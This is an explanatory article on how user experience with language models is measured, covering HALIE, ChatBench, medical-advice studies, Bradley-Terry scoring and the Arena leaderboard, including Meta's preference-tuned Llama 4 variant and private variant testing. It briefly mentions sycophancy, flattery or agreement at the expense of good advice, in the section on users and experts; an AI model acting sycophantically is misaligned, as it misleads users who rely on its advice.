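# Benchmarks of user experience with large language models

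## What a benchmark of user experience measures

A benchmark of user experience is a standard test of what a language model is like to use. Researchers and companies build these tests to learn whether people find a model helpful or tiresome, trust it, and would use it again. Most other tests of language models check only whether the answers are right.

A model can answer even a simple question correctly and still give the user a poor experience. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several models, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, a newer Chinese model, also named Jupiter, then added bullet points on its diameter, mass, lack of a solid surface and Great Red Spot, and closed with a sentence naming Jupiter again. Both answers are correct, but someone who only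 wanted the planet's name has to read past most of the longer one and may well be irritated.

Irritation of this kind makes up a large part of what people dislike. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 responses from a Chinese AI assistant that had drawn negative feedback from users. A language model labelled what had gone wrong, and people checked the resulting categories. Verbosity was the most common problem, at 34.3% of cases, while factual errors made up 11.0%. The labels are guesses at the users' reasons, and people can only object to errors they notice, so the true share of errors may be higher.

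### Why a correctness score misses the difference

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant that replies to users' messages. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the phenomenon that the score is meant to represent. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the dataset is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer matches the key.

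The answer key for the planet question is one word, "Jupiter". Both replies contain it, so both get full marks, and the score doesn't reflect the difference the reader felt. Most benchmarks work at least partly this way. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching. Human ratings appeared in 13.0%, and only 1.8% relied on them alone. Exact matching is popular partly because it takes little effort and always gives the same score for the same replies.

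The length of a reply is easy to measure. Borisov and colleagues collected 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each, and counted how many extra characters each model's reply used. Of the 76 models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the fewest extra characters, ahead of many newer and far more capable models. But they did not ask users what they thought of the replies, and some users, such as a pupil preparing a school talk on Jupiter, might prefer a longer reply with bullet points.

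### Experience, usability and satisfaction

The usual starting point for defining user experience is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an international standard that defines it as the perceptions and responses a person has from using a product, system or service, or from expecting to use one. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025. According to its notes, these responses include emotions, beliefs, preferences and comfort, as well as what users do and accomplish. Experience depends partly on the product and partly on the user's mood, skills, personality and past. Two people can therefore experience the same reply differently without either being mistaken. Research on language models usually uses the term slightly more narrowly, to mean what a person perceives and feels when using the system, including how useful, easy and pleasant it is.

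ISO defines the related concept of usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach those goals, and is the closest of the three to what people ordinarily call task success. Efficiency compares the result with the time, effort and money it took. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.

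For the person settling the bet, the two planet answers are equally effective, but the one-word answer is more efficient. Satisfaction depends on what the person wanted and expected, so a reply that delighted people two years ago may only meet expectations today. Hong and colleagues suggest that users' expectations may rise along with the models' abilities, but leave the question open. Task success also differs from the model's correctness, because a user can misread a correct but confusing reply, act on the misreading, and fail at the task.

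These definitions have critics. The *User Experience White Paper*, from a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, holds that no single definition suits every perspective on the subject. *User Experience Is All There Is* (Hassenzahl, Burmester and Koller, 2021) argues that the 2010 ISO definition shifted attention to the user but was still essentially about effectiveness and efficiency. A product can have no usability problems and still give nobody any pleasure, and most people readily distinguish enjoying a product from being satisfied with it.

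### Pragmatic and hedonic quality

The psychologist Marc Hassenzahl came to this view while running usability tests at Siemens in the late 1990s. In the essay *A Personal Journey Through User Experience*, he recalls users who got stuck on their tasks and needed help, then called the system "interesting" and even "engaging" in the interview afterwards. Something other than completing the task was shaping their opinion.

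Hassenzahl and his colleagues built a questionnaire from pairs of opposite words to measure user experience. Pairs such as "simple – complex" measure pragmatic quality, the system's perceived ability to help the user carry out a task. Pairs such as "interesting – boring" measure hedonic quality, which covers what users find pleasing in itself, such as the stimulation of something new or the chance to impress other people. They report that users in a first study perceived the two qualities as distinct, and that both contributed equally to the system's appeal.

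They later came to think that the hedonic side comes first. People pursue "do-goals", such as making coffee, for the sake of "be-goals", such as feeling close to the friends who will drink it. In one study of coffee-making, people who enjoyed it as a ritual found every step meaningful, while those who enjoyed it as a social occasion cared about choosing beautiful cups and pouring. People can bring both kinds of goal to a language model. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech wants a text and also wants to be a good friend to the couple. A fluent but generic speech would meet only the first goal.

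Hassenzahl and colleagues claim that people will not use a system that serves no be-goal, however usable it is. That seems too strong for software an employer requires. It fits better when people use a model for company or amusement, where task success hardly applies. The complaints in UXBench are a reason not to underrate pragmatic qualities. After verbosity, the most frequent complaints were unfinished tasks and misunderstood requests, which are pragmatic failings. A mismatch in emotional tone accounted for only 2.0%.

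### Ways of getting at experience

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so every benchmark relies on indirect evidence of it. An evaluation is first-person when the person who had the conversation judges it, and third-party when anyone else, or software, does. The evaluation framework HALIE makes the same distinction.

The most familiar record of a user's experience is a rating. The user marks a point on a scale, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), or between two opposite words, as in the Siemens questionnaire. Ratings can show whether an experience was good or bad and roughly how strongly the person felt about it, but not whether one person's 4 means the same as another's. Coarse scales also hide small differences. In a check by Hong and colleagues on 30 pairs of responses, scoring each response separately from 1 to 4 gave both the same score in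 60% of the pairs.

A rating can cover a single reply or months of use. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 411 responses to a survey on how satisfied people were with language models for different purposes. One of the 12 questions was an instruction to select option B, included to catch anyone who was not reading. The survey spread mostly through the social media of graduate students and professors, so it is safest to read the results as describing people like them.

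Researchers can instead show a user two replies and ask which is better. This pairwise preference does not require users to share a rating scale, and it can reveal differences too small to show up in ratings. But it cannot show whether either reply was good, and the comparison differs from ordinary use, where people mostly see one reply at a time.

Interviews can reveal reasons, including ones the researcher had not thought of, as they did at Siemens, but they are too slow to show how common a reason is. Studies with human participants also tend to be small. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei et al., 2026) cites a review of 548 user experience studies, which had a median of 20 participants.

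Behavioural data is available in far larger amounts. Logs can show what people did without a researcher's prompting, but not what they meant by it. For example, a user who shares a reply may be recommending it or complaining about it. The clearest signals are also rare. Hong and colleagues found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in about 40,000 conversations.

The remaining method is to have software predict the human verdict. It can cheaply estimate how users would judge thousands of replies, but it cannot show how anyone felt. People also find it hard to guess another person's verdict. When Hong and colleagues gave three customer-service professionals sets of 50 conversations, half with positive and half with negative feedback, they identified the user's verdict in 66% to 74% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

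### Three statistics

Studies that collect pairwise preferences often summarise them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor will beat the other.

Rank correlation measures how far two rankings of the same models agree. The usual version, Spearman's ρ (rho), is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For n models with no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

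UXBench Pro (Hong and colleagues) ranked seven assistants by Bradley-Terry strength and again by the share of simulated conversations that resolved the user's problem. The two rankings agree closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.857. One assistant moved two places between them, four moved one place, and two kept the same rank.

Ranks don't show how far apart the assistants are, though. Two of those assistants resolved 37.5% and 37.4% of conversations, yet they rank a full place apart. Results based on few models are also uncertain. In the original UXBench, Hong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the release dates of 16 models and the quality of their replies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong.

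Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If two raters each call 90% of replies good, they would agree on 82% of replies even if they assigned those ratings at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91% is therefore only 9 percentage points above chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Its variants differ in how they estimate chance and in how many raters they allow. When Bean and colleagues had two experts each review a sample of 46 papers, kappa averaged 0.524, which is moderate agreement. Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, since they may make the same mistake.

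### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test can measure the wrong thing even when raters agree and its rankings are stable. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

Borisov and colleagues scored replies by character count and did not check whether they were correct, because they considered their questions trivial for any modern model. A model that answered "Saturn" to the planet question would get a perfect score, because "Saturn" is one letter shorter than the correct answer, "Jupiter". This does little harm when comparing the wordiness of competent models. As a measure of user experience, however, the character count would lack content validity, which requires a test to cover all the important aspects of its subject.

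A test has ecological validity if its tasks resemble real use, and predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome, such as whether users return. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with measures of different things.

Desai and colleagues examined these last two kinds of validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings from benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In some cases, rankings agreed more between benchmarks that shared a format than between benchmarks that shared a subject.

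A test of user experience could fail in the same way, by measuring general ability or the judge's preferences instead. Borisov and colleagues, for example, cite several studies in which software judges preferred longer answers of comparable quality, so padding that annoys a user may raise a model's score.

User experience has no answer key to settle such doubts. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows a way around this problem from stated-preference economics, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. Economists can test whether the answers change as theory predicts. For example, people should not value protecting one lake more than protecting a whole district that includes it. Researchers could similarly test a measure of user experience by padding a one-word answer with filler and checking whether the score falls among users who wanted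 one word. Economists can also compare stated values with real payments, but that check has no direct equivalent when the respondent is a language model with nothing at stake. Human users lose time on a bad reply and can stop using the product, so researchers can at least compare what they say with whether they return.

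## First-person report and outside judgement

A person who has just used a language model knows things that the transcript leaves out, such as whether a reply was tiresome to read or missed what they had meant to ask. Yet in 2022 nearly all benchmarks gave a model a fixed text and scored its response with no user present. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad attempt to evaluate models with users across different types of task. Its framework, HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), gives researchers a way to record interactions and to sort what they might measure in them.

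### Recording an interaction

People use a language model through a system that also includes a screen with text boxes and buttons, and software that turns what they type into a prompt, the text that the model receives. HALIE describes the system at each moment by its state, which is mainly what appears on the screen. When the user takes an action, such as typing or clicking, the system moves to a new state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called an interaction trace, written [(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …].

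One quiz question in the study is about the share of people who, before Richard Nixon resigned, thought he should leave office. In the first state, the user sees the question, four percentages and an empty box. They might type "Nixon approval rating after watergate" and click a button. The software sends the query to the model and displays the reply, which creates a new state. The user can then rephrase the query or choose an answer. A conventional benchmark would keep only the model's answer to the original question. The trace also contains every failed attempt and the user's ratings from a survey at the end.

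### Three distinctions and eight cells

HALIE makes three distinctions. It separates the output, such as a finished crossword, from the process of producing it, and first-person from third-party judgement. It also separates quality, such as accuracy or fluency, from preference, meaning a person's attitude, such as enjoyment. For example, a reader may admire a story without liking it. These distinctions give eight combinations, and Lee and colleagues found measures for all of them.

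| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | First-person | Preference | How much a player enjoyed working with the model on a crossword |
| Process | First-person | Quality | How helpful a quiz-taker found the model |
| Process | Third-party | Preference | How many messages a crossword player sent |
| Process | Third-party | Quality | How many queries a quiz-taker needed per question |
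| Output | First-person | Preference | How satisfied a writer was with their metaphors |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Whether a chatbot's reply was specific to what the user had said |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | How interesting outsiders found the metaphors |
| Output | Third-party | Quality | Whether the final answer was correct |

An ordinary benchmark covers only the last row. The other rows need more interpretation. In the quiz, for example, Lee and colleagues treat a high number of queries as a sign of effort, so fewer is better. In the crossword, which people also do for fun, they treat a high number as a sign that players liked engaging with the model.

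### Results from five tasks

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces from paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers used four models. Three were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and Davinci, which it had not. The fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

In the social dialogue task, people discussed an everyday situation with a model and then marked its individual replies. TextDavinci led on most measures, including fluency, good sense and interest. But it tied with Davinci on the share of replies that did not put users off talking to the chatbot again, at 91%. Lee and colleagues suspect that Davinci caught up because more of its replies responded specifically to what the user had said (92%, against 83% for TextDavinci). When a user mentioned having a cat, all five of TextDavinci's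 sampled replies asked for the cat's name. Davinci's five included "What kind of cat?" but also "This sentence is false." The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the share of replies that did not put users off barely differed among the four models, ranging from 87% to 91%.

The crossword results are more troubling for anyone who relies on users' ratings alone. Players had half an hour with a puzzle and could message a model for help. They rated TextDavinci's helpfulness at 3.14 out of 5, while the other models scored between 1.92 and 2.27. Yet its players filled in significantly more letters correctly (by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce) on only one of the five puzzles, and did worse with it on another. With 350 players spread over twenty combinations of model and puzzle, each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the study could easily have missed real benefits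 on the remaining puzzles. The mismatch is clearer for TextBabbage, which players enjoyed more than Davinci or Jumbo, but they finished with the lowest accuracy, 47% of letters. When one player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, which France won, TextBabbage answered "The United States". Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help.

In the summarisation task, users and outside raters favoured different models. Users corrected a model's summaries of news articles. Those who worked with TextDavinci found it the most helpful and changed the least, about 12 words per summary compared with 16 for TextBabbage. The outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's unedited summaries consistent with the article, but only 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the article, which keeps a summary faithful but may leave an editor with more to rewrite.

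The quiz used questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Here users' ratings and accuracy mostly agreed. People using TextDavinci answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models, and also found it the easiest and most helpful to use. Lee and colleagues also compared how accurate the models were alone with how well people did using them, and the rankings sometimes differed. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone but tied for best as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Jumbo was the worst alone and Davinci the best, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Each subject had only six questions, so these reversals could depend heavily on which questions were used.

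For the metaphor task, 32 people wrote sentences that evoked a given metaphor, such as "Time is money", in ten-minute sessions. They were most satisfied with what they wrote with TextDavinci, while outside raters rated sentences written with Davinci highest, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People did accept Davinci's suggestions more often, 71% of the time against 51% for TextDavinci.

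### Later models

These models date from 2022 and are far weaker than today's. Lee and colleagues expected the gap between a model's performance alone and its performance with users to shrink as developers tuned newer models for chat. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested newer models on a larger scale. They took 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and had people answer some alone and others in conversation with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. They also put every question to each model 50 times with no user involved. They published 7,336 conversations and used some of them to train a user simulator.

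Part of the gap came from the test format. When a model had to answer with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. When the model could answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points.

The remaining difference was large enough to change how the models compared. Answering alone and in its own words, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 when people had first tried the question themselves. A model's accuracy when answering alone also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two kinds of test measured the same thing.

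The conversations help to explain this. Only 34% followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, gets an answer and submits it. In others, the user asked a related but different question, or left out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting because people with a real question have no text to copy. That is reasonable for most questions, but it makes the gap look larger than it would be for a student copying questions from a worksheet.

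Users also made up for the models' weaknesses. On moral reasoning, Llama alone scored 49%, while people using it scored 72% to 74%. In a reanalysis of the ChatBench data, Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that one helped more. They also found that skill at working with a model is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone, so a score from a test with users depends on who took part.

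ChatBench supports HALIE's claim about interaction, but it measures only accuracy, not whether people liked the conversation. The same is true of a newer medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The three models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who mostly used search engines or familiar health websites.

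The models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people then failed to pick the right condition from the several a model suggested. Scoring may also account for some of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any one correct condition, which favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average.

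*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first of these problems the preformulation gap. In a benchmark case, the relevant facts have already been selected and put into words, while a patient has to work out what to mention. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases.

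People can also fail to convey information to a model in other tasks. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared teams in which a person or a model described a visual layout for a model to reproduce. The teams with a person reproduced the layout less accurately, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong, and proportions are hard to describe in words.

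Both ChatBench and the medical study used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions that draw out what users omit. Bean and colleagues leave open whether progress on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users or only widen the gap between benchmark scores and results with real users.

### When the user and an expert disagree

A more recent study supports HALIE's other claim, that users and outsiders can judge a model differently. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Carebot, a chatbot for young people who look after a relative or friend. The team built it by further training Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, on 9,500 synthetic conversations between carers and a supportive companion. Experts who did not know which model had written each reply preferred Carebot to the original Gemma and called its replies warmer. A language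 model judge chose Carebot in 85% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent, though a second judge split evenly.

The researchers then had 90 young people use one of the two models and rate it. The average ratings were almost identical, 7.38 out of 10 for Carebot and 7.44 for the original. But 49% of Carebot's users found it too practical, compared with 13% of the original's. Among the original's users, 47% found it too emotional.

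The experts and the carers judged different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The experts compared single replies that the models gave to other people's messages, while the carers had whole conversations about their own lives. The researchers also assigned people to models by time slot rather than at random. About seven in ten of the original model's users had caring duties, against about half of Carebot's, which could have affected what users wanted from a reply.

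Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, made a closer comparison by having users and experts rate the same conversations. Their 31 participants had 155 conversations with five versions of a health coach, and three professional coaches later rated the transcripts on the same questions. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), users and experts scored 0.52 for usability and 0.48 for goal setting, but 0.25 for motivational interviewing, a style of coaching that helps people find their own reasons to change. This makes sense because a reader can see in a transcript whether the coach set a specific goal, but has to guess whether the user felt motivated.

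Whether to believe the user or an outside judge depends on the question. In the medical study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. If the second person had found that reply clear, kind and reassuring, no doctor could correct them, because they are the authority on how it came across to them. But the doctor is the authority on whether the advice was safe, and the person had asked because they did not know what to do.

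The word "helpful" mixes the two kinds of question. A crossword player who calls a model helpful may mean that the exchange felt supportive, or that the model improved their solution. Checking the answer sheet can refute only the second claim. It is better for a benchmark to ask people whether they felt helped and to measure separately how well they did. This is especially important because of sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of good advice), which can please the user while alarming an expert.

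Some questions need both the user's report and an outside judgement. A young carer knows whether they wanted comfort or a plan, but an expert may know that their situation calls for urgent action either way. The user can also better judge whether the response reflected what they meant, while the expert can better judge which follow-up question it should have included.

People may also seem to disagree when they are accurately judging different qualities. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked ten lay people and five physicians to rate models' answers to medical questions. The lay people rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more complete and accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Both groups could be right, since thorough medical answers are often difficult to follow. For Gemini, however, lay people's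 trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings. With so few raters, these results are only weak evidence of a general pattern.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), raters read other people's conversations and were instructed to judge them as if they were the users. That may reduce the difference between their judgements and the users' own, but the raters still have to imagine what the users wanted. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that when outside raters worked from transcripts, their scores for separate qualities, such as trust and satisfaction, largely reflected one overall impression.

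### The limits of self-report

Even when users are the authority on a question, their answers can be unreliable because they may not remember the conversation well. HALIE's crossword players had to sum up half an hour in a few ratings at the end. Longer delays are probably worse. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, one participant tried weeks later to reproduce their own judgements of a conversation. They matched 60% of their original choices between replies, slightly below their 63.6% accuracy in predicting the choices of people in six other conversations. They gave the same rating for clarity as before, but a different one for fit. This is only one person, but it is a reason to collect ratings during the conversation or soon after it.

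Novelty is harder to deal with. People may enjoy a model more while it is new, and get more out of it once they have learned how it responds. HALIE's quiz-takers adapted within a single session. One found that Davinci responded better to the opening of a sentence, "cancer is caused by...", than to a question about what causes cancer. A short study measures people partway through this learning, so its ratings may not hold a month later.

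People may also prefer what they are used to. In Srinivas and colleagues' study, 29.2% of participants with at least moderate experience of chatbots preferred the coach that gave advice straight away, as most chatbots do. None of the less experienced participants preferred it. The researchers suspect that familiarity explains the difference, but their percentages imply 7 out of 24 people against 0 out of 7, which could easily be chance.

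Most of these studies also paid people to do tasks they had not chosen. ChatBench's participants got $5 for answering 13 questions, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Someone who doesn't care about the answer to a physics question has little reason to be annoyed by a vague reply. In the medical study, people only imagined their symptoms, so they had none of the fear that might change how carefully a real patient reads. Paid participants may also stay in conversations that other people would abandon. HALIE's dialogue task required participants to continue until they had taken more than ten turns or the conversation had passed 250 words.

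Researchers can make the task more personal. Srinivas and colleagues let people choose from 33 situations, such as sleep or fitness problems, and Garg and colleagues let them raise their own concerns. But people then do different tasks, which makes their ratings harder to compare.

Finally, users rate the whole system, and may blame the model for a fault that lies elsewhere. In HALIE's crossword task, the screen showed the player's earlier messages, but the software sent only the latest one to the model, so even an excellent model would have lacked the context to answer a message like "no, the other one". Speed also matters, and Lee and colleagues left out some models that were too slow, including one about 50 times slower than Davinci. Garg and colleagues prompted both of their models to be practical and concise, and they suggest that Carebot may have followed this instruction more closely,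 in which case some of the complaints about Carebot were really about the prompt.

Many of these problems would shrink if more people used more models for longer, but that is expensive. In HALIE's summarisation task, having each person try all four models would have taken two hours instead of half an hour. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose that developers screen models with cheap tests that involve no users, refine them with simulated users, and save studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release.

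## Choosing between two models

The largest benchmarks of user experience ask people which of two responses they like better, which is much quicker than running a long study. The answers show preference but not satisfaction, which depends on how a response compares with what the person needed and expected. Someone who asks for a vegetarian restaurant and gets two steakhouses can prefer the one that serves an omelette and still be dissatisfied with both.

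### From votes to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, if two competitors have strengths a and b, then

P(first wins) = a / (a + b)

A competitor of strength 2 should beat one of strength 1 in two contests out of three. Software searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

The formula can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C equally often, their strengths are 4, 2 and 1, so A should beat C four times out of five. This prediction fails if preferences are circular, for example if people prefer A's brevity to B's lists, B's lists to C's jokes, and C's jokes to A's brevity.

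The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths. Doubling every strength does not change any probability, so the scores have no natural zero and no point at which a model becomes good. Four hundred bad chatbots could produce the same leaderboard as four hundred good ones. A preference score therefore cannot be used as a measure of satisfaction.

### Arena

The best-known benchmark of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026. That June, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its leaderboards also cover images, video and programming.

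The method has changed little since *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced it. Anyone can visit the site, type a question and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the person cast it before seeing the names. People can vote as often as they like.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first and second, with scores of 1,527 and 1,520. These scores are Bradley-Terry strengths on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. By the chess convention, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 7 points means winning about 51% of contests. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM with a score of 1,305, would win about 22% of its contests with the leader.

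Small gaps like these make exact ranks unreliable, so Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could hold within the margins of error. In one version of the board from late 2026, the third-placed model scored 1,511, plus or minus 6, and had a rank spread from first to eighth.

A model can also improve in other ways without scoring higher on the board, which measures preference in everyday chat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,502, while the company's much older Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,503. Many of the questions people ask may be too easy to show what the newer model can do.

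### Correcting for style

People can compare two answers' length and layout at a glance, but checking their facts takes work. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each measure gets its own score, much as each model does. A model's score then estimates how it would do against an answer in the same style.

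They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20-token difference produces a larger value for short answers, where it is much more noticeable.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone.

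Correcting for length can go too far. An answer that works through a problem step by step tends to be both longer and better, so the correction may attribute its win to length rather than quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would be needed to separate the two.

It isn't obvious that a benchmark of user experience should correct for style, since a clear layout is part of what an answer is like to read. The corrected leaderboard is a better guide to substance, while the uncorrected one is closer to what voters liked. Neither shows whether people enjoy long answers in daily use, and verbosity was the most common complaint in UXBench. Someone choosing between two answers may reward thoroughness without reading all of it, then resent it when they need one fact quickly.

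### The experimental Llama 4

According to Willison's software blog, Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. That put it in second place. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users who tried the public model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it.

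They were using a different version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the board and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that in these contests the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

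By November 2026 the public version of Maverick ranked 260th. Many of the models above it were newer, but it also ranked below two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, even though Meta had said in its announcement that Maverick beat GPT-4o on many benchmarks. This strongly suggests that style won votes, but doesn't prove it, because the two versions of Maverick may have differed in other ways too.

### Private testing

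The experimental Maverick was one of many variants that companies tested on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the months before the release, Meta had 27 private variants there under code names, and Google had 10. The paper draws on 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

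A model's score depends partly on luck, because it varies with the voters and questions the model happens to get. If a company enters several variants and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be a lucky one. This breaks the assumption behind Bradley-Terry scores that each one comes from an unbiased sample of contests.

Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, entered as a test, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

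Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits that noise when it keeps the highest of several scores. Arena's operators have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the top score by about 11 points.

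Luck alone should produce an advantage of about 11 points. The leader on the late 2026 board had a margin of error of 10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5, and the luckiest of 50 identical copies would on average score a little over two standard errors too high. This advantage is small across the whole board but useful near the top, where 11 points separated fifth place from thirteenth in November 2026.

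Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck on a score fades as the released model collects new votes. If a company had tested more than 10 models at once, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This corrects for luck, provided that the company releases the same model it tested. But if the variants really differ, the company is also selecting for the tastes of Arena's voters, and that advantage doesn't fade. The operators see this as a benefit, because they think a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but it is a benefit only to the extent that Arena's voters resemble the model's eventual users.

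The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies simply build more models. In an earlier reply, the operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed by that reply because he thought it ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and quietly drop the rest.

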